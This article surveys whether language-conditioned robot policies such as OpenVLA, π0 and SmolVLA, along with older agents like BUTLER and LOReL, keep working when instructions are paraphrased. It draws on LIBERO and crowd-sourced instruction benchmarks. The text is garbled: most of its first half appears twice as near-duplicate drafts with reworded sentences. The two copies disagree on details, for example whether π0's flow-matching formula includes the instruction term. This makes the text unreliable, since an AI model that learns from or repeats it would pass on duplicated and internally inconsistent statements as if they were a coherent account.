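# Whether robots that follow natural-language instructions still follow them when they are reworded

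## How a robot turns a sentence into action

A language-conditioned robot takes its task from a sentence in ordinary language. Someone types "put the bowl on the stove", and a learned controller turns that sentence and the robot's camera images into arm movements. In their survey of the field, *Bridging Language and Action*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say the main reason to build such robots is that people who cannot program could still tell a robot what they want.

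People will word the same instruction differently. One says "put the bowl on the stove", another says "set that bowl on the burner", and a robot that follows only the first wording is not much use to the second person. Researchers heavily tested how robots handle such rewording in 2025 and 2026, mostly on simulated arms. An *embodied agent* is a physical robot or simulated body that perceives a scene and acts in it.

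### Policies, goals and paraphrases

The learned controller is called a *policy*. It is a function from what the agent observes, plus an instruction, to the agent's next actions, and the usual notation is

π(a | o, ℓ)

which stands for the probability of action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation is one or more camera images, often with the angles of the robot's joints. "Language-conditioned" means only that ℓ is among the inputs.

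A *goal* needs a definition that does not depend on any particular wording. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the simulated tabletop benchmark on which most later tests build, defines a goal as a function that takes the state of the world and returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. One task has the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". Its task file lists two conditions, that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is inside it. The attempt succeeds if both hold at some moment before the time limit. The scoring does not use the instruction, so an experimenter can reword it without changing the test for success.

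Two instructions can be defined as *paraphrases* if they specify the same goal in the same scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a success test, and a paraphrase changes only the instruction. "Pick up the bowl" and "pick up the black dish" specify the same goal on a table with one black bowl, but may not on a table with a black bowl and a white one. Paraphrases in this sense can also differ in meaning. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove gently" share a success test, though a user might care about the difference.

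*Grounding* is the step that connects the words to the scene. It links "bowl" to a particular object, "on" to a relation between two objects, and "turn on" to a movement of a knob.

### Same goal, same behaviour; different goal, different behaviour

A robot that follows instructions should behave the same way when two instructions have the same goal, and differently when their goals differ.

A robot at a table with a bowl and a stove might be given one of two instructions, "put the bowl on the stove" or "turn on the stove". A policy that puts the bowl on the stove whatever anyone types would get a perfect score on paraphrases of the first instruction without following instructions at all, as typing "turn on the stove" would reveal. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that, under paraphrase, a policy robust to rewording looks the same as one that doesn't read the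 instruction. A second policy might respond correctly to those two exact strings and do nothing when it receives any other. It would separate the two tasks perfectly but fail when someone says "burner" instead of "stove".

A real policy called SmolVLA behaves somewhat like the second imaginary policy. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a test of SmolVLA and other policies on ten tasks that share one scene. Each policy received the task's own instruction, another task's instruction, or the task's own instruction with a few neutral words added. Given another task's instruction, every policy did the newly named task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never did the original one, so all of them met the second requirement fairly well. SmolVLA and another policy, X-VLA, would therefore both have passed a test that only swapped tasks, but they responded very differently to added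 words. Two neutral words cut SmolVLA's success from 77.6% to 16.0%, and eight cut it to 2.4%. X-VLA succeeded in 97.6% of episodes with the original instruction and 98.2% with eight extra words.

### One command, step by step

Most of the policies in this literature are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Researchers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text on the web to do things like answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. That model turns an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" into action in the following steps.

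1. The software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector of numbers.
2. A camera supplies one image, 224 pixels square. Two image encoders turn it into features for small patches of the picture. One encoder contributes more about what things are, the other more about where they are.
3. A small network called the projector maps the image features into the space that the word vectors occupy. Picture and sentence now form a single sequence.
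4. A language model, Llama 2, processes the whole sequence. Here, information from the word "bowl" can combine with information from the patches that show one. The image encoders never receive the sentence, so whatever grounding OpenVLA achieves has to happen at this stage.
5. The model outputs seven action tokens, one after another: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper. Each token stands for one of 256 bins that divide up the range of movement in the training data. To make room, the developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so what was once a rare scrap of text now means a small movement.
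6. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again with the same sentence, about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

The loop ends when the success test returns 1 or time runs out. OpenVLA carries nothing over from one step to the next. Its input at each step is a single image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025).

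OpenVLA processes the instruction's wording again at every step, rather than converting it once into an explicit goal that it stores in place of the wording. Two paraphrases are different token sequences, and nothing in the architecture forces them to produce the same movement, so if they do, it is because of training.

Other VLAs follow roughly the same first four steps and differ mainly in how they produce the action. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists the current options: token-by-token decoding, as above; direct regression to numbers; and diffusion and flow matching, two related methods that start from random noise and refine it into a motion. Three more policies come up often.

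**OpenVLA-OFT** is OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of demonstrations for particular tasks. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values for several future steps at once. On LIBERO, the model predicts eight actions, and the arm carries out all eight before the model predicts again. With a wrist camera and joint readings as extra inputs, it averaged 97.1% success across four LIBERO suites, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA.

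**π0**, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, have the expert produce 50 future actions together by flow matching. It begins with random numbers A and improves them in ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

Here v is the direction of change that the network computes, and o includes the images, the joint angles and the command. The command therefore influences all ten refinements. Fine-tuned on LIBERO, π0 averages a 94.2% success rate in the comparison published with OpenVLA-OFT.

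**π0.5** is its successor, trained on a much broader mixture that includes other robots, web images and spoken guidance from human supervisors. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the model first writes a short subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then acts on that text:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

where ℓ̂ is the subtask. The person's own words ℓ do not appear in the first factor. When the model runs this way, two wordings that lead to the same subtask lead to the same distribution over movements. A rewording can still do damage, but it has to do it by changing the subtask. (Some systems go further and put a separate language model above the controller to interpret the request.)

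### Learning from labelled demonstrations

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records images and actions, and each recording gets a sentence saying what the task was. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded (a, o, ℓ)

The exact sentence that accompanies a task's demonstrations is its *training instruction*, which papers also call the canonical instruction. The training objective scores only actions. It doesn't require "stove" and "burner" to have the same effect, or the policy to use the sentence at all, so the policy learns to use the sentence only where doing so helps predict the next action.

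Often it doesn't help. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) works out when it does. Write κ for the goal. Without a sentence, the best a policy can learn is a mixture over the goals that the observation leaves open:

p(a | o) = Σ_κ p(a | o, κ) · p(κ | o)

If the same starting scene served ten different goals in training, p(κ | o), the probability of each goal given the observation, is nearly flat. The policy then needs the sentence, because without it the policy in effect picks a goal at random. If each scene went with a single goal, p(κ | o) is concentrated on that goal and the sentence adds nothing. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of this second kind, removing the language input raised success by about 2.7 points.

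Even a task that depends on the instruction may depend on it only briefly. Kim, Finn and Liang describe a two-armed robot that must scoop raisins, pretzels or a nut mix with a spoon. The instruction matters when the spoon moves toward one of the three, and hardly at all before or after. Imitation learning spreads its training signal over the whole task, and policies can learn to rely on visual cues instead. The researchers countered this with FiLM, which uses the instruction to rescale image features inside the vision encoder. Without FiLM, the robot chose the right ingredient 33% of the time, the same as guessing. Their LIBERO policies do not use FiLM, which matters when interpreting results for "OpenVLA-OFT".

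Even if training forces the policy to use the sentence, a policy trained on ten tasks with one fixed sentence each only needs to tell ten strings apart. It can do that by understanding them, or by treating each string as a label, the way a vending machine treats "B4", and attaching a learned routine to it. Both solutions fit the demonstrations equally well.

Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in the original LIBERO experiments. They compared ordinary task descriptions with strings like "Task 5", passed through the same text encoder, and found no statistically significant difference in how well the policy learned. They explained that the sentence embeddings only helped the policy distinguish the tasks. I would be cautious about this result because the policies were small 2023 networks, not VLAs, and the ten tasks took place in mostly different scenes, so a policy could have told them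 apart from the images alone.

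## How a robot turns a sentence into action

A language-conditioned robot takes its task from a sentence in ordinary language. When someone types "put the bowl on the stove", a learned controller uses that sentence and the robot's camera images to move an arm. The main reason for building such robots, according to the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), is that people who cannot program could still tell a robot what they want.

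People word the same instruction differently. One person says "put the bowl on the stove" and another says "set that bowl on the burner", and a robot that follows only the first wording is not much use to the second person. Researchers extensively tested whether robots can handle such rewording in 2025 and 2026, mostly on simulated arms. An *embodied agent* is a physical robot or a simulated body that perceives a scene and acts in it.

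### Policies, goals and paraphrases

Researchers call the learned controller a *policy*. It is a function from what the agent observes, plus an instruction, to the agent's next actions, and the usual notation is

π(a | o, ℓ)

which stands for the probability of action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation is one or more camera images, often with the angles of the robot's joints. "Language-conditioned" means only that ℓ is among the inputs.

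A *goal* needs a definition that does not depend on any particular wording. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the simulated tabletop benchmark that most later tests build on, defines a goal as a function that takes the state of the world and returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. One of its tasks has the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The task's file lists two conditions: the top drawer is open, and the bowl is inside it. An attempt succeeds if both hold at some moment before the time limit. The scoring does not use the instruction, so an experimenter can reword it without changing the test.

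Two instructions can be defined as *paraphrases* when they give the same goal in the same scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its instruction, environment and success test; a paraphrase changes only the instruction. "Pick up the bowl" and "pick up the black dish" give the same goal on a table with one black bowl, but may not if there is also a white bowl. Under this definition, instructions with different meanings can also count as paraphrases. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove gently" share a success test, even though gentleness may matter to the user.

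*Grounding* is the step that connects words to the scene. For example, it connects "bowl" to a particular object, "on" to a relation between two objects, and "turn on" to a movement of a knob.

### Same goal, same behaviour; different goal, different behaviour

A robot that follows instructions should behave the same way when two instructions share a goal and differently when their goals differ.

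Suppose a robot has a bowl and a stove in front of it and two possible tasks, "put the bowl on the stove" and "turn on the stove". A policy that puts the bowl on the stove whatever anyone types would succeed on a hundred rewordings of the first instruction. Its paraphrase score would be perfect, but typing "turn on the stove" would reveal that it doesn't follow instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that, under paraphrase, a policy that ignores the instruction looks the same as one that is robust to rewording. Testing only the two original instructions would miss a different failure. A policy that responds only to those exact strings would separate the tasks perfectly, but it would do nothing if someone said "burner" instead of "stove".

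A real policy can come close to recognizing only the exact wording of its instructions. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a test of several policies on ten tasks that share one scene. Each policy received the task's own instruction, another task's instruction, or the task's own instruction with a few neutral words added. Given another task's instruction, every policy did the task it named in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never did the original one, so all of them told the tasks apart fairly well. Swapping instructions alone would not have revealed how differently two of the policies, SmolVLA and X-VLA, handled added words. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 77.6% to 16.0% with two neutral words added and to 2.4% with eight, while X-VLA's was 97.6% with the original instruction and 98.2% with eight extra words.

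### One command, step by step

Most of the policies in this literature are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Researchers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web to do things like answer questions about pictures. They then train it further to output robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released VLA of the same name, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. OpenVLA processes an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" in the following steps.

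1. The software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector of numbers.
2. A camera supplies one image, which the system scales to 224 pixels square. Two image encoders turn it into features for small patches of the picture. One encoder contributes more about what things are, the other more about where they are.
3. A small network called the projector maps the image features into the space that the word vectors occupy. Picture and sentence now form a single sequence.
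4. A language model, Llama 2, processes the whole sequence. Here, information from the word "bowl" can combine with information from the patches that show one. The image encoders never receive the sentence, so whatever grounding OpenVLA achieves has to happen at this stage.
5. The model outputs seven action tokens, one after another: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper. Each token stands for one of 256 bins that divide up the range of movement in the training data. To make room, the developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so what was once a rare scrap of text now means a small movement.
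6. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again with the same sentence, about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

The loop ends when the success test returns 1 or time runs out. OpenVLA carries nothing over from one step to the next. Its input at each step is a single image and the instruction, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025).

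OpenVLA takes the wording of the instruction as input at every step and never replaces it with a stored, explicit goal. Two paraphrases are different token sequences, and nothing in the architecture forces them to produce the same movement, so if they do, it is because of training.

Other VLAs work in much the same way until they output an action. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists the current options: token-by-token decoding, as above; direct regression to numbers; and two related methods, diffusion and flow matching, which refine random noise into a motion. Three more policies recur in the tests.

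OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that uses a different method of *fine-tuning*, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of demonstrations for particular tasks. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values for several future steps at once. On LIBERO, the model predicts eight actions at a time, and the arm carries out all eight before the next query. With a wrist camera and joint readings as extra inputs, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% success on LIBERO, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA.

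π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, have the expert produce 50 future actions together by flow matching. It begins with random numbers A and improves them in ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

A ← A + δ · v(A, o, ℓ)

Here v is the direction of change that the network computes from the command, the observation and the current draft of the motion, so the words can influence all ten refinements. π0 averages 94.2% when fine-tuned on LIBERO.

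π0.5 is its successor, with a much broader training mixture that includes other robots, web images and verbal instructions from human supervisors. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the model first writes a short subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then acts on that text:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

where ℓ̂ is the subtask. The person's own words ℓ do not appear in the factor that produces the movement. When the model runs this way, two wordings that lead to the same subtask lead to the same distribution over movements. A rewording can still do damage, but only by changing the subtask. (Some systems go further and put a separate language model above the controller to interpret the request.)

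### Learning from labelled demonstrations

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records images and actions, and each recording gets a sentence saying what the task was. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded (a, o, ℓ)

A task's *training instruction*, also called the canonical instruction, is the exact sentence that accompanies its demonstrations. The training objective scores only actions. No term requires "stove" and "burner" to have the same effect, or requires the policy to use the sentence at all. Training therefore encourages the policy to use the sentence only where it helps predict the next action.

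Often it doesn't help. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) works out when it does. Write κ for the goal. Without a sentence, the best a policy can learn is a mixture over the goals that the observation leaves open:

p(a | o) = Σ_κ p(a | o, κ) · p(κ | o)

If the same starting scene served ten different goals in training, the distribution of goals given the observation, p(κ | o), is nearly flat. Without the sentence, the policy in effect chooses a goal at random. The sentence adds nothing if each scene had only one goal, because the observation already determines κ. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where each scene identifies its task, removing the language input raised success by about 2.7 points.

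Even when a task depends on the instruction, the robot may need it only briefly. In an example from Kim, Finn and Liang, a two-armed robot must scoop one of three ingredients with a spoon. The instruction matters mainly once the robot has the spoon and must move toward an ingredient. Imitation learning trains on every moment of the task, and the policy can learn to rely on visual cues instead of the words. To counter this, the researchers added FiLM, which uses the sentence to rescale the image features inside the vision encoder. Without FiLM, the robot went for the right ingredient 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Their LIBERO policies do not use FiLM, which matters when interpreting results for OpenVLA-OFT.

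Even if training forces the policy to use the sentence, it only needs to tell ten strings apart when there are ten tasks with one fixed sentence each. It can do that by grounding the words, or by treating each string as a label, like "B4" on a vending machine, and attaching a learned routine to it. Both solutions fit the demonstrations equally well.

The original LIBERO experiments gave a hint of this. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary task descriptions with strings like "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the policy learned. They concluded that the sentences only served to differentiate the tasks. The result is weak evidence on its own. The policies were small 2023 networks, not VLAs, and the ten tasks took place in mostly different scenes, so the images could have been enough to distinguish them without any label.

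Short fixed labels are the norm well beyond LIBERO. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most robot policies use language primarily to identify the task, and that a typical recording is labeled with something like "open the drawer". *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

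The language model inside a VLA was pretrained on a vast amount of text in which people use "stove" and "burner" in similar ways, and it would be odd if none of that carried over. But fine-tuning may weaken what it learned, because it repeats a few fixed sentences many times. Kim, Finn and Liang trained for at least 50,000 steps on batches of at least 64 examples. The demonstrations for LIBERO's Goal suite contain 52,042 frames, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). A run of that length goes over the data about sixty times, and each of the suite's ten sentences appears in roughly 320,000 training examples, always with the same wording.

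### LIBERO

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another (lifelong learning) retains the old ones and learns new ones faster. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations on a simulated arm. VLA researchers use it more simply, training and testing on the same tasks. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard selection as 40 tasks in four suites of ten.

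| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | What the sentence specifies | Scene entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The layout; the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls to move | 0 bits, if no two layouts coincide |
| Object | The item that goes in the basket, with a separate scene for each task | The name of the item | 0 bits |
| Goal | Only the goal; objects and positions stay the same | The whole task | 3.3 bits |
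| Long | Longer tasks with several stages, across nine scenes | Several objects and steps, which the scene mostly gives away | at most 0.2 bits |

The last column measures how uncertain the task remains once the starting scene is known. The formula comes from *RoboFollow* (2026). With equal numbers of demonstrations per task, it is

H = Σ_s (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total. Goal has one scene for ten tasks, so H = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. In Long, according to the parse of the task files in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), eight of the nine scenes host a single task and one hosts two, which gives 0.2 × 1 bit.

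Spatial, Object and Goal each isolate one kind of knowledge that a robot might transfer from task to task. The designers had to change the scene between tasks to vary where objects are in Spatial and which objects are present in Object. Goal varies only what the robot must do, so it is the only suite whose tasks all start from the same scene. As a side effect, it is the suite where a policy cannot succeed without the instruction.

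In the Spatial demonstrations, each layout always comes with the same target, so a policy can learn to choose the bowl from the layout and ignore the sentence. This explains the zeros in the table, even though a person facing two identical bowls would need to be told which one to move. Object is similar. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* counts five other instructions that a robot could validly carry out in an Object scene, against nine in Goal, but the Object demonstrations never include those five.

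Researchers usually test VLAs by following the OpenVLA experiments. They remove failed demonstrations, fine-tune on each suite separately, then run 500 attempts per suite from the benchmark's own starting configurations. Some later policies are trained on all four suites together. Either way, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the test tasks have the same objects, backgrounds, success tests and instructions as the training tasks, and only the objects' starting positions shift slightly. The policy is therefore never tested on a new instruction, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that a policy can score highly without using the instruction at all.

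## Instructions written by people

Embodied-agent benchmarks that predate LIBERO had far more varied wording because their designers paid people to write the instructions, and people rarely describe a route or chore the same way.

### Several descriptions of one task

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) built Room-to-Room, described in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, in which a simulated agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. They sampled 7,189 routes and collected three instructions for each from a pool of more than 400 crowd workers. Workers explored each route in an interactive 3D view and had to "write directions so that a smart robot can find the goal location". The directions could describe a different path as long as it led to the goal.

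The three instructions for a route are paraphrases because they share a start and a goal, but they differ in the details they give as well as in vocabulary. For one route through an office building, one worker gave the number on the destination's door, 359, while another left it out and wrote "Go into the first room on your left".

The usual division into training and test data does not isolate the effect of wording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) lists 14,025 instructions for training, 1,020 for validation in the same 61 buildings, 2,349 for validation in 11 new buildings and 4,173 for testing in 18 more. Dividing each figure by three gives whole numbers of routes that add up to exactly 7,189. The three instructions for each route therefore evidently stay in the same set, so an agent is never tested on a new description of a route it trained on. If it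 fails on a test instruction, the cause may be the new route rather than the new wording. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) describes a larger dataset of the same kind, with 126,000 instructions for 16,500 routes in English, Hindi and Telugu.

For *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) collected descriptions of household chores, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. They generated 8,055 demonstrations in simulated rooms, and at least three workers described each one after watching a video. Other workers then compared the three descriptions without seeing the video. If a majority picked the same one as the odd one out, the researchers discarded it and had someone else write a replacement. The discarded descriptions typically had a wrong direction or a wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato. Removing them makes it less likely that a failure caused by a mistaken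 description will be counted as a failure to understand a paraphrase. But the first baseline model succeeded less than 5% of the time, so its success rate could hardly drop further when the wording changed.

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained an agent called BUTLER on goals generated from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for things like the object and the destination. They tested it on goals written by ALFRED's workers, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from its training goals, including "chill" and "rag". Success across all six task types fell from 19% to 8% in rooms used in training, and from 10% to 3% in new rooms.

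The researchers found this encouraging and described simple pick-and-place tasks as quite generalizable to human language. That seems generous, since success on even those tasks fell from 24% to 10% in new rooms. Across all tasks, BUTLER lost more than half of its successes in familiar rooms and about 70% in new ones. These drops were only 11 and 7 percentage points because it failed so often to begin with. There were also only 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones, so the 3% success rate in new rooms represents about four tasks.

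### What a pretrained text encoder carries over

BUTLER's errors in vision and navigation make it hard to tell what the wording did. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, had a cleaner setup, with agents that succeeded on about 90% or more of their training instructions. The agents moved around a simulated room and learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for success. All the training instructions came from two templates:

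- "Find a X". The room contains two movable objects and the agent has to lift the right one, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time.
- "Put a X on the Y". The agent has to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray, so guessing succeeds about 17% of the time.

For the test instructions, native English speakers supplied synonyms for the nouns, so that "find a pillow" became "find a cushion", and crowd workers wrote free-form phrases. For the finding task, 40 workers each looked at a room with one object in it and wrote down what they saw. For the putting task, workers had to ask somebody to place a red object on a white one without mentioning the colors. Hill and colleagues preferred this to having people rewrite the templates, because a user who instructs a robot starts from the scene, not from someone else's sentence. In the finding task, the workers' phrases contained 557 different words,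 compared with 82 in the templates. In the putting task, they contained 180, compared with 19 in the templates.

The best agents processed instructions with BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. BERT turns each piece of a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it. The researchers kept BERT *frozen*, so its weights did not change while the agent learned to act. In the notation for policies, this means

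π(a | o, ℓ) = g(a | o, f(ℓ))

where f is the frozen encoder and g is everything the agent learns. Pretraining has already placed "find a cushion" near "find a pillow" in the space of f. If g responds to nearby vectors in similar ways, the agent will lift the pillow in both cases, although it never met the word "cushion" in training. Without pretraining, nothing connects the two words.

To test this, Hill and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with fixed random ones and kept the architecture the same. The simplest version of the agent averaged the vectors over the sentence.

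| Test wording | Finding, BERT | Finding, random | Putting, BERT | Putting, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, as in training | 93% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Synonym for the object | 77% | 49% | 94% | 59% |
| Synonym for the destination | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Synonyms for both | – | – | 57% | 15% |
| Free-form human wording | 76% | 48% | 49% | 39% |

With random vectors, the finding agent does no better than guessing when the noun changes, as one would expect if it had learned each instruction as an arbitrary label. BERT's vectors restore much of the lost performance, which is good evidence that text pretraining can help an agent follow instructions that use synonyms.

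The transfer was incomplete. With both nouns replaced, the averaging agent succeeded 57% of the time, whereas the results for the single replacements would predict about 0.94 × 0.74 ≈ 70% if the two kinds of error were independent. Some of the synonyms were also loose. One test instruction replaces "tray" with "box", which works only because nothing else in the room could be the box.

On free-form instructions in the putting task, BERT's advantage over random vectors shrinks to 10 points. Typing errors seem to have caused much of the difficulty. Workers wrote "Keep the cup in atub" and "toyvehicle", for example. Hill and colleagues therefore added *typo noise* in training, replacing each character with one from a neighboring key 1% of the time. This raised success on free-form instructions from 43% to 70% for an agent that combined BERT with a trained layer linking words to image features.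 An agent with no pretraining reached 56% with typo noise and BERT's way of splitting words into pieces, beating the averaging BERT agent. Typo noise also raised the success of the agent with the trained layer from 67% to 79% on instructions that used synonyms for the destination, even though these contained no typos. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the trained layer from overfitting to the templates.

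They also argue that their best agents were close to the highest achievable score, because people did no better. Five human testers, given other people's instructions, succeeded 75% of the time on finding tasks and 69% on putting tasks. Some instructions were too ambiguous to follow reliably, such as "put a toy on the bed" when every object could be a toy. But the averages do not show whether the agent and the people failed on the same instructions. The agent may have misunderstood some clear ones and guessed right on some ambiguous ones.

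### Robot arms

Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, used a simulated arm that picks up a cup and pours its contents into a bowl. The bowls came in five colors, two sizes and two shapes, so commands often needed an adjective to identify the right one. Five graduate students watched videos of the robot and wrote 200 commands. The researchers turned these into templates and added synonyms to build a generator that could produce 99,864 different sentences, of which they used 45,000. Each word was represented by a frozen, pretrained GloVe vector, which, unlike a BERT vector, does not depend on context.

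Stepputtis and colleagues then collected 160 new sentences from four people who had not contributed to the training data. Success on the whole sequence fell from 84% to 64%. Success at picking up the cup fell only from 98% to 93%, while success at pouring fell from 85% to 69%. Robots can get more wrong in pouring instructions, which specify a bowl and sometimes a quantity. They had already attributed the lower pouring score on generated sentences to greater linguistic variety.

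The mildest drop in this group comes from Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. Their system, LOReL, does not map a sentence directly to movements. It works like this:

1. A classifier learns to judge whether the change between two images fulfills an instruction. The instruction reaches it through a frozen, pretrained encoder called DistilBERT.
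2. A separate video model, which receives no language, predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions.
3. In simulation, the planner samples 200 series of actions, scores the predicted outcomes with the classifier, and samples again around the best 10%. After three rounds, the robot carries out the winner.

Nair and colleagues tested a simulated robot on six tasks, using the original commands and four kinds of rewording. The robot had a drawer, a faucet and two mugs in front of it. For the human wording, they asked nine volunteers to rephrase each command creatively. They also trained the same architecture without the pretrained encoder.

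| Command | Example | Pretrained encoder | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "turn faucet left" | 56% | 40% |
| Unseen verb | "rotate faucet left" | 51% | 33% |
| Unseen noun | "move dark cup right" | 51% | 39% |
| Unseen verb and noun | "shut cabinet" | 47% | 17% |
| Written by volunteers | "Spin nozzle left" | 46% | 21% |

Rewording lowered scores by at most 10 points with the pretrained encoder and by as much as 23 points without it, even though scores without it were already lower. The gap is largest when both the verb and the noun are new and hardly any familiar words remain in the sentence.

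Nair and colleagues also tried two longer commands on a physical arm, this time with a system trained on crowd workers' descriptions of the arm's recorded behavior. "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully" succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 for "Open the left drawer". A longer command to move a stapler succeeded in 5 of 10, the same as the short version. Ten trials per command are too few to detect anything but a large drop.

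*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) simulates a desk with 34 tasks, for which people wrote over 400 instructions. Its standard test uses new wordings that are absent from the training data. A baseline policy that used language-model embeddings succeeded 53.9% of the time when trained and tested on the same desk. There is no matching score for the training instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 46.1% failure rate comes from wording.

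One kind of failure does look linguistic. The policy sometimes performed the right action on the wrong block, confusing red with blue. Mees and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which gives sentences containing "red" and "blue" similar embeddings. The same property helped Hill and colleagues' agents. An encoder trained on text puts words close together when people use them in similar ways, as they do with "cushion" and "pillow" and with "red" and "blue". This is harmful when the two words call for different actions.

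In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) collected five human-written paraphrases for each of 300 pick-and-place tasks for a robot arm, as a supplement to their method, DeL-TaCo. They trained and tested the method only on templates and left the human wording to future work. The paraphrases would have made a demanding test, because workers saw the template along with videos of the task, and the form rejected paraphrases that were too close to the template or to the worker's other answers. People who describe a task freely sometimes write the training sentence by accident, as some of Hill and colleagues' workers did, but Yu and Mooney's rules prevented this.

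### Why the drops were smaller than in many VLAs

| Agent and task | Template wording | Human wording | Paraphrase cost | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER, familiar rooms | 19% | 8% | 11 points | 42% |
| BUTLER, new rooms | 10% | 3% | 7 points | 30% |
| Finding, averaged BERT | 93% | 76% | 17 points | 82% |
| Putting, averaged BERT | 99% | 49% | 50 points | 49% |
| Putting, BERT with typo noise | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 71% |
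| Pick and pour, GloVe | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 76% |
| LOReL, pretrained encoder | 56% | 46% | 10 points | 82% |
| LOReL, trained from scratch | 40% | 21% | 19 points | 53% |

Some of these drops are more than mild, but most are modest next to SmolVLA's loss of about 62 points from two added neutral words. VLAs have also shown large losses on controlled sets of paraphrases such as LIBERO-Para. This is surprising at first, since a VLA contains a far more capable language model than BERT. Only some of the possible explanations have been tested.

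There is good evidence that text pretraining helps. Hill and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with random ones, and Nair and colleagues compared a pretrained encoder with one trained from scratch. In both cases, pretraining reduced the drop in performance caused by synonyms. But VLAs also have text pretraining, so it cannot explain why the older agents differ from them.

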